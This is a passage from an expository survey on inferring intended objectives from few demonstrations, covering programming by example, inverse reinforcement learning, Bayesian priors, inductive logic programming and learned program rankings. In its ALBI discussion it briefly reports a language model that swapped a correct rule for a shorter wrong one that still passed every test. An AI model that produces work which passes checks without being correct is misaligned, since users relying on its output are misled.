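# Inferring Intended Objectives from a Few Demonstrations with Background Knowledge

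## Why a few demonstrations do not determine an objective

Inferring an objective from demonstrations means working out what somebody wants done from a record of that person doing it. A demonstration may be an input paired with the right output, or a sequence of situations and the actions a person took in them. The objective may be a program, a goal, or a numerical measure of how well things are going. Researchers study the problem because people often find a task easier to show than to describe in a formal language, and because most people will show it only once or twice. But a few demonstrations always fit many objectives, which differ on cases that nobody has demonstrated. To choose one, a system has to rely on something besides the demonstrations, usually called background knowledge.

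### One row of a spreadsheet

*Learning to Learn Programs from Examples* (Ellis and Gulwani, 2017) describes a user who has a column of untidy text and wants a second column containing only the years. The user fills in one row by hand, entering "1993" next to "Missing page numbers, 1993". A programming-by-example system, which writes a program from example inputs and outputs, then has to complete the column. The user might have meant the year, the first number in the row, the last number, the first number after a comma, or the fixed text "1993" in every row. All five candidates reproduce the demonstration exactly, but they do not all give the same output on the next two rows, where the user wants 1995 and 1992.

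| Candidate | "Missing page numbers, 1993" | "64-67, 1995" | "1992 (1-27)" | Rows that remove it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First number | 1993 | 64 | 1992 | "64-67, 1995" |
| Last number | 1993 | 1995 | 27 | "1992 (1-27)" |
| First number after a comma | 1993 | 1995 | no output | "1992 (1-27)" |
| The constant 1993 | 1993 | 1993 | 1993 | both |
| The year | 1993 | 1995 | 1992 | neither |

Neither new row would be enough alone. If the user also supplied the answer for "64-67, 1995", the last number and the first number after a comma would survive beside the year. If the user supplied the answer for "1992 (1-27)" instead, the first number would survive. Both answers together leave only the year, but only out of these five. "The largest number in the row" fits all three rows, and so does "the first number with four digits". An entry such as "2101-2118, 1996" would remove both, and a little thought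 would then produce other candidates that fit all four. (Ellis and Gulwani put the count of consistent programs in realistic cases at around 10^100.)

Asking the user for more rows helps up to a point, but each extra row takes effort that the method was meant to save. Ellis and Gulwani report that Microsoft refused to ship Flash Fill, the Excel feature that completes columns this way, until it could learn common scenarios from a single example.

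A more detailed demonstration also helps. *Introduction to Inductive Synthesis* (Solar-Lezama, 2018) uses the example of the factorial function, which multiplies a whole number by all the smaller ones down to 1. Someone who wants this function might give the example that 6 produces 720. Multiplying the input by 120 also produces 720, as does (n + 2)(n + 3)(n + 4), which is 8 × 9 × 10 when n is 6. For an input of 5, the three rules give 120, 600 and 504. Writing out the working as 6 × (5 × (4 × (3 × (2 × 1)))) rules out the other two rules. However, the working still fits a program that multiplies those same six numbers for every input, and it doesn't show what should happen at zero.

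### What "intended" adds to "consistent"

Solar-Lezama distinguishes finding a program that matches the observations from knowing whether it is the program the user was looking for. To state the difference precisely in Ellis and Gulwani's notation, suppose the user means to run a program on N inputs and has supplied the outputs for only L of them. A program p is consistent if p(xᵢ) = yᵢ for each of those L inputs, which a computer can check by running p. The intended program must also produce what the user would have typed for the other N − L inputs, and the demonstrations do not contain that information.

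The user does not always need the exact program. On a spreadsheet where no page number has four digits, "the largest number" correctly picks out the year, and the mistake is harmless until somebody pastes in new data. The user may also have no settled intention for some inputs, such as whether a row with no year should produce an empty cell or a warning. Many users will not have thought about it, so there is no intention for the system to recover.

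### The same problem for behaviour

Suppose a person enters a park and walks around the edge of a lawn to a gate on the far side, although cutting across the grass would be shorter. An observer might infer that the person wants to reach the gate and also wants to spare the grass. But the person may instead want to keep their shoes dry, or may like the shade along the path. All of these explain the walk, but on a dry day a person who cared about their shoes would cut across, while one who cared about the grass would still go around.

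The research literature uses standard terms for such cases. A situation, or state, is everything about the present that affects what can happen next, such as where the walker stands and whether the grass is wet. An action is something the walker can do in that situation, such as stepping in some direction. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A reward function assigns a number to each combination of situation and action, so that better behaviour earns a higher total. In a simpler version that some papers use, the number depends on the situation alone.

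A Markov decision process is the model of the world in which all this takes place. It consists of the possible situations, the possible actions, the probability of each next situation given the present situation and action, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend on the present situation and action and not on the earlier history. Many authors count the reward function as part of the process. Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), leave it out, which is convenient when the reward is the unknown. With rewards attached to situations, the value of a policy from a starting situation s₀ is the average, over whatever chance may bring, of

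R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …

and an optimal policy is one that makes this value as high as possible from every starting situation.

Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers an agent's reward function from its policy or observed behaviour (Arora and Doshi, 2018, *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*).

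Ramachandran and Amir give a small example in which an expert's behavior fits more than one objective. The process has four states, and the expert keeps returning to one of them, s₁. The expert's action in s₁ leads back to s₁ with probability 0.4, to s₂ with probability 0.3 and to s₃ with probability 0.3. The expert may value s₁ itself, or it may just as well value s₂ or s₃ and return to s₁ in order to reach them. They conclude that such problems typically provide too little information to identify a single reward function, and that the result should be a probability distribution over reward functions.

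More data would not fully solve the problem. A user who filled in every row of a spreadsheet would settle what the program must do on that spreadsheet, but in IRL even complete knowledge of the policy does not determine the reward. For example, doubling every reward changes no decision. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) therefore begins by describing the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. The main reason to infer a reward function rather than copy the policy, as Ramachandran and Amir explain, is that a system can use it to compute a new policy when the environment changes. Reward functions that fit the original policy equally well can recommend different actions in the new environment.

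According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), a common response to this ambiguity has been to add constraints or assumptions until the data single out one reward function. Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate the whole set of rewards compatible with the expert's behaviour, which only postpones the choice among them. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also works with such a set and still needs separate strategies for dealing with the ambiguity.

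The two lines of research developed separately. Solar-Lezama traces the programming side to Patrick Winston's work at MIT in 1970 on learning descriptions from examples, and to Summers, who in the mid-1970s looked for systematic ways to turn a demonstration into a program with loops. The behavioural side comes partly from control theory. *Fitting a Linear Control Policy to Demonstrations with a Kalman Constraint* recounts how Kalman worked out, in 1964, the conditions under which a linear policy is optimal for some quadratic cost. Stuart Russell posed the problem for machine learning in 1998.

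### Bayes' rule for objectives

Both problems fit one formula. Write o for a candidate objective and D for the demonstrations. Bayes' rule then gives

P(o | D) = P(D | o) × P(o) / P(D)

P(o) is the prior, the weight of candidate objective o before any demonstration. P(D | o) is the likelihood, the probability of these demonstrations if o were the true objective. P(o | D) is the posterior, the weight of o after the demonstrations. P(D) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all candidates, and dividing by it makes the posterior weights add up to 1.

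Suppose, using invented numbers, that the prior for the spreadsheet example is 0.35 for the year, 0.30 for the first number, 0.20 for the last number, 0.10 for the first number after a comma and 0.05 for the constant. Suppose also that the user makes no typing errors and picks a row without regard to how instructive it is. All five candidates output "1993" for the demonstrated row, so every likelihood is 1 and the posterior equals the prior. The demonstration rules out a vast number of other programs but does not separate these five. If the user then adds the answer "1995" for "64-67, 1995", the first number and the constant have a likelihood of 0 and drop out. Dividing the remaining weights by their sum of 0.65 gives about 0.54 for the year, 0.31 for the last number and 0.15 for the first number after a comma.

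The year was 1.75 times as probable as the last number before this second demonstration, and it still is afterward. Under these assumptions, demonstrations can only eliminate candidates, so the prior alone determines the order of those that remain.

### Three places for background knowledge

The formula has room for background knowledge in the candidate space, in the prior and in the likelihood.

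The candidate space is the range of objectives over which the sum runs. A language with operations for digits, commas and positions, but none for dates, may be unable to express "the year", or may express it only through a clumsy pattern. In the park, a model whose situations record only the walker's position cannot represent a wish for dry shoes. A missing candidate has in effect a prior of zero, so no number of demonstrations can raise its probability.

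The prior encodes expectations about which objectives people tend to have. For example, people extract years from tables more often than they extract whatever number follows a comma. Ramachandran and Amir tested such knowledge on adventure games in which an agent explores a dungeon for treasure. Situations that differ in one detail often have similar rewards (once the agent is picking up the treasure, it hardly matters whether a door is locked), so they wrote a prior that favours similar rewards for neighbouring situations. With it, they recovered the rewards significantly better than with priors that lacked this knowledge. Because they generated the games themselves, the result shows what a suitable prior can do but is weaker evidence of how often one will be available. If a poor prior gives the true objective a probability above zero, demonstrations that favour that objective over its rivals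 can still raise its probability.

The likelihood depends on assumptions about how people produce demonstrations. If the walker knew that crossing the grass was possible and chose the best route, going round is evidence of some reason to avoid the lawn. If the walker never noticed the shortcut, going round was about equally probable whether or not the walker cared about the grass, so the observer learns almost nothing about whether the walker cared. More data do not reliably correct a wrong assumption, because an observer who mistakes a habit for a deliberate choice will grow more confident in the wrong objective with every walk.

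### The claim that shared knowledge is enough

Inductive programming is the automatic construction of programs from examples and background knowledge. Gulwani, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue in *Inductive Programming Meets the Real World* (2015) that it can learn from few examples because "users and systems share the same background knowledge". In one of their examples, a system that manages a user's contacts infers from a few examples that anyone married to a member of the user's family belongs in her circles. It can infer this rule because it already has facts about who is related to whom. A system without those facts would have only a list of names.

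Gulwani and colleagues use "background knowledge" more narrowly than the Bayesian picture suggests. They mean mainly facts, definitions and constraints, which they contrast with the prior distributions used in other kinds of machine learning. In terms of Bayes' rule, definitions mostly shape the candidate space. That cannot be the whole explanation, because a language that can express "the year" in the spreadsheet example can very probably express "the last number" too. Some further preference is needed to choose between them, and the method Gulwani and colleagues describe for building such systems includes a ranking step.

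The user and the system "share" knowledge without ever having compared what they know. Where their knowledge agrees, it is usually because a designer studied what users ask for and built the system accordingly, and a single demonstration gives little warning when a particular user wants something else. Arora and Doshi's survey of IRL lists this sensitivity to prior knowledge among the field's central challenges. The thesis is best treated as a claim to test. One can keep the demonstrations fixed, change only the candidate space, the prior or the assumptions about the demonstrator, and count how often the system is still right about cases that were not demonstrated.

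## Limiting which programs can be considered

A designer can give a learner knowledge by restricting the programs it can write. Inductive programming does this with background facts, rule templates and small special-purpose languages, which shape the set of candidate programs before the user demonstrates anything. A smaller set is quicker to search and contains fewer programs that fit the demonstrations by accident, but it helps only if it still includes the intended program.

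### Rules that follow from examples and background facts

Inductive logic programming (ILP) is the branch of inductive programming in which facts, examples and learned programs are all logical statements. The statement boss(lucas, john) applies a predicate, "is the boss of", to two people. A rule, or clause, has a conclusion on the left and conditions on the right, and the sign ":-" between them means "if". The learner receives background knowledge B, positive examples E⁺ that should come out true and negative examples E⁻ that should not. It looks for a set of rules H, the hypothesis, such that

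B ∪ H ⊨ e for every e in E⁺, and B ∪ H ⊭ e for every e in E⁻.

The symbol ⊨ means "entails". B and H together must prove every positive example and no negative one. H must also respect a language bias, which determines, for example, which predicates a rule may use and how many conditions it may have.

The contact-list example of Gulwani and colleagues shows how much such restrictions can do. The system already holds the facts boss(lucas, john) and boss(john, lucy), and it receives one example, boss(lucas, lucy). It also has a meta-rule, which is a template with blanks where the predicates should be. This one has the name "chain":

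P(x, y) ← Q(x, z), R(z, y)

To explain the example, the system matches P(x, y) with boss(lucas, lucy), so P is boss, x is Lucas and y is Lucy. It then needs a person z who connects Lucas to Lucy through known facts. John does, if Q and R are both boss. Putting variables back in place of the names gives

boss(X, Y) :- boss(X, Z), boss(Z, Y)

or "the boss of my boss is my boss". Because boss appears on both sides, the rule is recursive and covers a hierarchy of any depth.

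This method is meta-interpretive learning. Muggleton (2024), in *Domain-Specific Languages and Background Knowledge*, defines it by adding a set of meta-rules to the ILP problem and admitting only hypotheses that follow those templates. One example was enough for the boss rule because one template and one predicate allow exactly one single-clause program, and the example confirmed that it works. Suppose the background also recorded that John shares an office with Lucy. Then `boss(X, Y) :- boss(X, Z), shares_office(Z, Y)` would prove the same example, but it would also make Lucas the boss of anyone who shares an office with a member of his staff. The user would have to supply a negative example, or the system would need a reason to prefer one rule.

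Technical conditions can also exclude the intended rule. In Muggleton's version of the chain template, the predicate in the conclusion must rank above both predicates in the conditions in a fixed ordering, which guarantees that proofs end. No predicate ranks above itself, so the boss rule would not be a candidate. Prolog, the usual programming language for ILP, can indeed run forever on that rule. A designer could avoid this problem by adding a separate predicate for a person's direct superior, but would have to think of it beforehand.

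### Languages for one kind of task

A domain-specific language is a small programming language that can express only the tasks of one field. Flash Fill's language can cut pieces out of a text, change their case and join them. If a user types the first two words of a cell in lower case, Flash Fill can learn the program

Concatenate(ToLower(SubString(v, WordToken, 1)), " ", ToLower(SubString(v, WordToken, 2)))

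where v is the text in the cell. In a general-purpose language, a program that does this on weekdays and returns nothing at weekends would fit the example equally well. Flash Fill's language has no operation for reading the calendar, so that program is not a candidate.

FlashExtract, a related system, extracts fields from text files and web pages. The user highlights one or two instances of a field, such as the phone numbers in a file of addresses, and the system looks for a program that finds the rest. Programs in its language can select lines that start with, end with or contain some pattern, or lines at regular intervals. If every contact takes up four lines, "lines that start with a bracket" and "the last line of every block of four" may both select the phone numbers. But if a contact has no street address, the later lines shift and the second program selects the wrong ones.

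According to Gulwani and colleagues, designers of such a language begin by reading help forums and running user studies to find out which tasks people commonly want done. They then look for a language that can express many of those tasks but is narrow enough that a system can learn programs in it from a few examples.

Higher-order functions, which take another function as an argument, provide knowledge that is not specific to one field. The function fold goes through a list and combines its elements using a given function, so fold (+) [1, 2, 3, 4] gives 10. A learner that has fold does not need to learn how to write the loop. Igor2, a system that learns functional programs, received examples of reversing lists with zero to three elements and produced a program that reverses a list of any length. It used fold from its background knowledge and constructed the function to pass to it, which puts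 one element at the end of a list.

Such functions mainly make useful programs shorter. Muggleton describes a robot waiter that moves along a table, turns each cup over and pours tea or coffee depending on what the guest wants. The program takes six clauses when the background knowledge contains only simple actions and tests, and four when it also contains "until" and "if-then-else". Muggleton's system tries programs with fewer clauses first, so it finds the shorter version much sooner.

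*Learning Repetitive Text-editing Procedures with SMARTedit* explains that people want a system that can express many programs, but a more expressive language needs more examples to pick out the right one, and few users will provide even ten. Lau, Wolfman and colleagues (2003), in *Programming by Demonstration Using Version Space Algebra*, address this conflict with a compact way of storing candidates. A version space is the set of all candidates that fit the examples so far. The algebra builds the version space for a whole program out of smaller ones for its parts. If a program had 100 independent parts with ten possible choices for each, there would be 10^100 programs, but a computer could store them as 1,000 entries. When a new example arrives, the system rules out choices part by part, without listing whole programs. The saving shrinks when the parts depend on one another, because the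 system must then track combinations.

Lau and colleagues report that their text editor, SMARTedit, can generalise correctly from as few as one or two examples. Compact storage lets a computer handle all 10^100 candidate programs, but it doesn't rule any of them out, so the computer needs a separate ranking to choose the right one.

### How many examples a space of a given size needs

A counting argument relates the size of the candidate space to the number of examples. It assumes that the intended program is in the space, and that the examples are independent random draws from the same source as the inputs the program will meet later. Call a candidate bad if it gives the wrong output on more than a fraction ε of those inputs. A bad candidate fits one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, and fits m of them with probability less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). If there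 are |H| candidates, the probability that at least one bad candidate fits all m examples is below |H| × e^(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ gives

m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With that many examples, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every surviving candidate is correct on at least a fraction 1 − ε of inputs. Muggleton credits the bound to Blumer and calls it the "Ohm's Law of Machine Learning".

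Setting ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05 allows a program to be wrong on a tenth of inputs and the guarantee to fail one time in twenty. A space of 1,000 candidates then needs 100 examples. A space of 10^100, the number of consistent programs Ellis and Gulwani gave for realistic cases, needs 2,333. The number of examples grows only logarithmically with the size of the space, but both figures are far greater than one.

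A designer who thinks some programs more likely than others can do better by treating them unequally. Give each candidate h a prior P(h) before seeing the examples, with all the priors adding up to no more than 1, and allow h a share δP(h) of the permitted failure probability. The same steps lead to

m ≥ (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / ε

for the program h that the learner returns. Equal priors of 1/|H| give back the first formula. A program with a prior of one half still needs 37 examples, and even a prior of 1 would only bring this down to 30. The numbers stay high because the guarantee holds whether or not the priors are any good. A designer may have put half the weight on a useless program, and the examples have to be numerous enough to expose it.

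These bounds therefore cannot explain a system that succeeds after one example. With m = 1 and δ = 0.05, the counting formula gives an error rate of about 3 even for a space with a single candidate, and an error rate cannot exceed 1. The formulas also do not show that one example must fail, because they give a number of examples that is sufficient in the worst case. When Flash Fill gets a column right from one row, it relies on an empirical fact about what users want. For example, most people who type "1993" beside an untidy reference want the year, and the designers prepared for that.

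Even with a narrow language, a learner can need many examples to recover the exact rules. In *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*, Borys and Stepanova (2026) used Popper, a leading ILP system, to learn how a simulated robot should build towers of blocks. The rules specified which material belongs at which height, what counts as a tower and where towers may stand. Although they chose the permitted predicates separately for each rule, Popper needed an average of 243 positive and negative examples to get all three exactly right, 166 of them for the definition of a tower. When they picked the examples by hand so that each ruled out more alternatives, 77 were enough. The counting argument assumes random examples, so it does not account for how a helpful teacher can reduce the number needed.

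### Languages that omit the intended program

*Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020) warns that too little background knowledge may exclude a good hypothesis. For instance, in *ADVENT*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested whether Aleph, an older ILP system, could learn nine kinds of poker hand from examples. It learned none of them. Its background knowledge let it pick out a card from a hand and read the card's suit and rank, but gave it no way to state that two cards were different. A rule for recognising a pair must require two different cards of the same rank, because otherwise it can count one card twice and find a "pair" in every hand.

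Yu and colleagues also tried a representation that gave each card a fixed position. Aleph then learned six of the nine, but it needed ten rules for a pair, one for each choice of two of the five positions. Defining a straight in the first representation requires arithmetic on ranks, which was also missing.

Yu and colleagues then had language models invent the missing predicates. They presented the hands as trains with differently shaped cars, so that the models could not just recall the rules of poker. Across seven models, the combined system found the correct rule in 58% of trials. This rose to 80% when Prolog ran each proposed predicate on some of the examples and the model could revise it after seeing the results. Asking the model to criticise its own proposals gave 73%. They counted a trial as a success only if the system found the true rule. This is a stricter test than fitting the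 examples, but they applied it in only one domain.

A single demonstration may not reveal that the language can't express the intended program, because a wrong program such as "the last number" fits the first row. The problem tends to become clear with many examples, because no short rule fits them all.

Experts have traditionally filled such gaps. Lau, Domingos and Weld, in *Version Space Algebra and its Application to Programming by Demonstration*, say that building in the relevant domain knowledge can be very difficult and slow. Yang, Wu and Yue (2025), in *Hypothesis Generation via LLM-Automated Language Bias for ILP*, use language models for the whole job. One model proposes predicates after reading sample descriptions and another criticises the proposal, for up to five rounds. A third model turns every description into logical facts, and an ordinary ILP solver searches for rules.

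On Zendo, a puzzle about arrangements of coloured pieces, the method reached accuracies of 76.7% to 81.3%, depending on the language model. A method in which the models directly wrote and refined the rules reached 46.7% to 60.0%. On an easier task about which shoes suit a business occasion, the direct method did better, with at least 95% against about 88%. The generated vocabulary seems to help most where relations between objects matter. However, each data set had 100 labelled samples, so the experiment is weak evidence about learning from one or two.

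### Irrelevant knowledge

A designer might respond by putting everything that could ever be useful into the background. The trouble is the rate at which the candidate space grows. Cropper (2019), in *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, gives a limit for meta-interpretive learning. With t templates of at most j conditions each, p predicates and programs of n clauses, there are at most

(t × p^(j+1))^n

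programs. For four templates with two conditions, ten predicates and three clauses, this comes to 6.4 × 10^10. One more predicate that serves no purpose raises it to 1.5 × 10^11. But if the new predicate is useful and shortens the intended program to two clauses, the number falls to 2.8 × 10^7, over two thousand times fewer than at the start. One good addition can pay for several useless ones.

Ten useless predicates, however, would multiply the space by 512. With the same ε and δ as before, the number of examples required by the counting bound rises only from 279 to 342. On these figures, irrelevant knowledge increases the difficulty of the search far more than the number of examples needed for a reliable result.

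Cropper tested this on learners that add every program they learn to their own background knowledge. In one experiment, each task was to build a random Lego structure on a board with six positions, and the learner had 60 seconds per task at each program length. A learner that kept every program began to get substantially worse after 12,000 tasks, and by 20,000 it could solve only about 80% of them. A version that discarded duplicate programs solved all of them and, by the end, learned three times faster.

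The result was different in a second experiment, in which a robot carried a ball around a grid. The learner that remembered everything lost less than one percentage point, because it could nearly always reuse an earlier program and rarely had to write more than two clauses. Cropper reports that he had expected it to become overwhelmed. He also tried a method that forgot predicates according to their estimated usefulness, but it forgot almost nothing and brought no clear benefit. In both experiments he counted the tasks for which the learner found some program within the time limit. He did not test whether those programs were right about new cases, so the results don't show how often the learner found what a user would have meant.

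Yu and colleagues saw both effects in their poker experiments. When the language model could use predicates from earlier hands, success on the straight flush rose from 63% to 94%, because it could combine "all the same suit" with "consecutive ranks". Success on the plain flush fell from 100% to 91%. They suspect that the earlier predicates distracted the model, since a flush only requires the cards to share a suit.

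Another approach keeps all the predicates but removes pointless combinations of them. In *Honey, I Shrunk the Hypothesis Space (Through Logical Preprocessing)*, Cropper, Gouveia and Cerna (2025) start from eight predicates for numbers and lists, which can form at least 3,183,545 rules with at most four conditions and four variables. Many of these rules are useless for any task, such as one that requires a number to be both odd and even. Others are redundant, such as one that requires a number to be odd and also an integer. Their program, Shrinker, uses the background knowledge to find such rules before it processes any examples. In some experiments, ten seconds of this preparation cut the learning time from over ten hours to two seconds.

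Cropper and colleagues prove that Shrinker never removes an optimal program, meaning one that scores best on the training data by a measure such as length. That makes it a safe way to save time, but it does little for a user whose example is ambiguous. "The year" and "the last number" are both sensible programs, and Shrinker would probably keep both.

### Wrong facts and coincidences in the background

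In its basic form, ILP assumes that background knowledge is true. Suppose Lucas is Lucy's boss, the background knowledge wrongly lists Lucy as Tom's boss, and the user correctly states that Lucas is not Tom's boss. The rule that a boss's boss is also a boss then implies that Lucas is Tom's boss, which contradicts the user's negative example. A strict learner discards the rule, however many positive examples support it. Solvers that tolerate noise, like the one Yang and colleagues used, can keep a rule that gets a few examples wrong if the alternative is much longer. Gulwani and colleagues acknowledge that users may provide incorrect background knowledge and suggest borrowing methods for detecting outliers, but they do not measure how much these mistakes affect learning.

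Incomplete facts can also cause errors, because Shrinker assumes that anything absent from the background is false. If a contact list includes no manager who is also a relative, Shrinker may delete every rule that mentions both conditions. This doesn't affect the current list, where such a rule would never apply, but it matters if the user wanted a rule about relatives at work and later adds such a contact.

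*ALBI* (Benterki, Vain and colleagues, 2026) instead loosens the restrictions on candidates. A language model proposes rules, Prolog checks them against the examples, and the model tries again after a failure. On 30 standard ILP tasks, all three language models tested found a program that fitted every example, as Popper did. Unlike Popper, they worked without declared limits on the length of rules and the number of variables. They sometimes used operations that nobody had declared, such as a test that two things are different, which Aleph lacked in the poker experiments. As a result, nobody can list the candidates in advance, so |H| in the counting bound has no known value.

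One of the 30 tasks, which had no negative examples, was to learn the rules of a standard analysis that finds which memory locations a program's pointers may refer to. Popper found a program that fitted the examples, but according to Benterki and colleagues it relied on coincidences in the background facts and would fail on larger inputs. One language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, produced the textbook rules on its first attempt. Another, GPT 5.4 Pro, produced a correct rule but, when asked later to simplify it, replaced it with a shorter rule that was wrong yet still passed every test.

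## Ranking the programs that fit the examples

Even in a narrow language, many programs usually fit the examples. Ellis and Gulwani put the number at up to about 10^100. To choose among them, a learner needs a score that ranks them. This score plays the role of the prior in Bayes' rule. Early systems mostly preferred simple programs. During the 2010s, researchers began to learn rankings from tasks that people had wanted done.

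### Simplicity as a prior

One measure of simplicity is description length, the number of bits it takes to write a program down. A program of ℓ bits can be given the weight 2^(−ℓ). These weights add up to at most 1 if no program is the beginning of another. Each extra bit halves the weight, so a program that is ten bits longer than another starts with about a thousandth of its weight.

The conversion also works backwards, with −log₂ P(o) as the length in bits of an objective whose prior is P(o). Taking logarithms in Bayes' rule gives

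−log₂ P(o | D) = −log₂ P(o) − log₂ P(D | o) + log₂ P(D)

The last term is the same for every candidate, so the most probable objective is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to describe the objective and then the demonstrations given that objective. Statisticians call this the minimum description length principle. The obituary *Raymond J. Solomonoff 1926-2009* credits it to Jorma Rissanen and traces it to Solomonoff's work. If the user makes no typing errors, a program that reproduces the examples needs no extra bits to describe them, so only the program's length matters. If the user mistypes one row in twenty, a short program with a note of the exception can take fewer bits than a long program that reproduces the mistake.

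Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, gave the idea its most general form. He assigned a prior to every sequence of symbols, based on the programs that would make a universal computer print it. A universal computer is one that can run any program at all. In the notation of Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, the weight of a string b of zeros and ones is

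λ_U(b) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ))

Here U is the computer and ℓ(ρ) is the length of program ρ. The sum runs over the programs whose output begins with b, leaving out any that only add bits to a program already in the sum. The result is roughly the probability that U would print b if coin flips determined each bit of its program. A string gets a high weight if short programs print it or if many programs do.

Suppose the string so far is ten zeros. In Python, a program that prints zeros forever takes two lines. A program that prints ten zeros and then ones forever needs a counter and a second loop. Both fit the string, but the first is much shorter, so a prior based on program length in Python favours another zero.

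### The language decides what is simple

Practical systems often use a probabilistic grammar, which builds programs from rules and gives each rule a probability. A program's prior is the product of the probabilities of the rules that build it. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum, so a computer can score a program by adding a rule's log probability each time the program uses that rule.

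Suppose a user types "Sipser" beside "Mark Sipser". The user may want the second word or the last word, and the two programs give different results on "Ana Maria Lopez". In a small grammar with invented probabilities, every program picks one word by its position. It counts from the start with probability 0.7 and from the end with probability 0.3. The position number is 1 with probability 0.5 and 2 with probability 0.25. If we add a LastWord operation that programs use with probability 0.2, the old rules apply with the remaining probability of 0.8.

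| Program | Prior in the first grammar | Prior after adding LastWord |
|---|---|---|
| Second word | 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.175 | 0.8 × 0.175 = 0.14 |
| Last word | 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 | 0.2 |

The first grammar returns "Maria" for the new row and the second returns "Lopez". The first grammar could already express everything the second can, but the new operation reverses the ranking of the programs by giving the last word a shorter name.

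Neth makes the same objection to Solomonoff's prior. A designer could build a universal computer with a basic instruction that prints ten zeros and then ones. On that computer, printing zeros forever would take a longer program, so after ten zeros the prior would favour a one. Neth calls such machines "gruesome", after Nelson Goodman's invented colour "grue", which describes things that are green if already observed and blue otherwise. Solomonoff's definition gives no reason to prefer a natural machine to a gruesome one.

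Defenders reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. For any two general-purpose languages, such as LISP and Python, the lengths of the shortest programs for a string differ by at most a constant that does not depend on the string, because a program in one language can start with an interpreter for the other. According to *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025), the constant may be large but is irrelevant for long enough strings. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) applies this to prediction. On a sequence that some program generates, the number of wrong predictions cannot exceed the length of the shortest such program, so changing the language changes the number of errors only by a constant.

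This does little to help a user with one example. An interpreter of only 125 characters takes up 1,000 bits, so the limit on wrong predictions could rise by 1,000, and many spreadsheets have fewer rows than that. A demonstration that fits both programs also does not correct their order. Looking for an especially natural machine does not remove the problem either. One proposal accepts only machines that a short program can simulate on some reference machine, but *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* points out that somebody then has to choose the reference machine.

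A related guarantee limits the damage that a poor prior can do in the long run. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, considers a predictor that takes a weighted average of many others and shifts weight towards those that do well. A predictor's penalty for each outcome is −log₂ q, where q is the probability it gave that outcome. The total penalty of the average exceeds that of any predictor i by at most −log₂ w(i), where w(i) is its starting weight. If w(i) is 1/1,024, the excess is at most ten bits, however long the sequence runs. But the theorem holds for any positive starting weights, so it gives no particular reason to base them on simplicity.

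Solomonoff's full prior is also impossible to compute. Sterkenburg presents an argument, which goes back to Hilary Putnam, that no computable method can learn to predict every computable sequence. For any such method, one can construct a computable sequence that defeats it by computing the method's prediction at each step and choosing a next digit to which it gave a probability of at most one half. A real system has to use an approximation, and Neth shows that different computable approximations do not always come to agree as data accumulate. A designer who uses an approximation may therefore lose the long-run reassurance as well.

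### Learning the ranking from users' tasks

If the choice of language largely determines which program is chosen, it makes sense to fit the ranking to what people want. When an Excel user types "Mr. Roger" beside "Roger", Flash Fill has to work out where each part of the output came from. The "M" must be a constant, because "Roger" does not contain one. The "r" could also be a constant, or it could be the first letter of the name in lower case, or the last letter. There are more than 1,000 ways to locate the "r" and more than 10,000 ways to locate "Roger", so over ten million programs fit this one example.

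A rule that treats very short pieces as constants would get this case right. It would fail when a user types "M.Sipser" beside "Mark Sipser", because the single letter "M" has to come from the name. In *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example*, Singh and Gulwani (2015) used both cases to motivate a ranking that combines many clues. The clues include the length of a piece, whether its neighbours are constants, whether its case changes, and how often users need the pattern that locates it. Each program's score is a weighted sum of the clues.

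Each training task came with five input-output pairs, so nobody had to write model solutions. A program counted as correct if it fitted all five pairs, and as incorrect if it fitted one but failed another. Training adjusted the weights to reduce the number of cases in which the highest-scoring incorrect program outscored the highest-scoring correct one. The order among correct programs didn't matter, since any of them would fill in the column properly.

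Singh and Gulwani tested the method on over 175 tasks from the Excel product team and help forums, keeping the test tasks separate from the training tasks. They compared it with a hand-written ranking that chose the smallest and simplest program. The learned ranking cut the average number of examples needed from 4.17 to 1.48. In one random division of the tasks, a single example was enough for 91 of 123 test tasks (74%) with the learned ranking, and for none with the hand-written one.

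The averages may understate the difference because the experiment stopped at five examples. The hand-written ranking used all five on 72 of the 123 tasks, compared with 4 tasks for the learned ranking. However, a program counted as "correct" if it agreed with five rows, so it could still have failed on a sixth.

Simplicity does not always do as badly as this. Gulwani and Jain (2019), in *Programming by Examples*, report a later test on 640 tasks, with about 100 others for training. They counted how often the top-ranked program was correct:

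| Ranking | One example | Two examples |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22% | 60% |
| Shortest program | 37% | 69% |
| Fewest constants | 38% | 60% |
| Short, with few constants | 44% | 72% |
| Learned ranking | 65% | 81% |

The learned ranking did slightly better with one example than random choice did with two. By that measure, knowing what users tend to want helped about as much as one extra example. Preferring programs with few constants helped with one example but did no better than random choice with two.

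Users do not all want the same thing, however. Gulwani and Jain suggest learning separate weights for each person or organisation, so that a system could read dates in European order for some and American order for others. Natarajan, Simmons and colleagues also aim at personalised programs in *Learning Natural Programs from a Few Examples in Real-Time*. They added a learned ranking to PROSE, Microsoft's software library for programming by example, and combined this ranking with the search for programs.

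### How "Oliver" became "Do. Oliver"

A ranking can fail even when each of its preferences is reasonable. Ellis and Gulwani describe a user who wants to add a title before each name in a column of professors' first names. The user types "Dr. Rebecca" beside "Rebecca". PROSE produced "Do. Oliver" for the next name, "Oliver".

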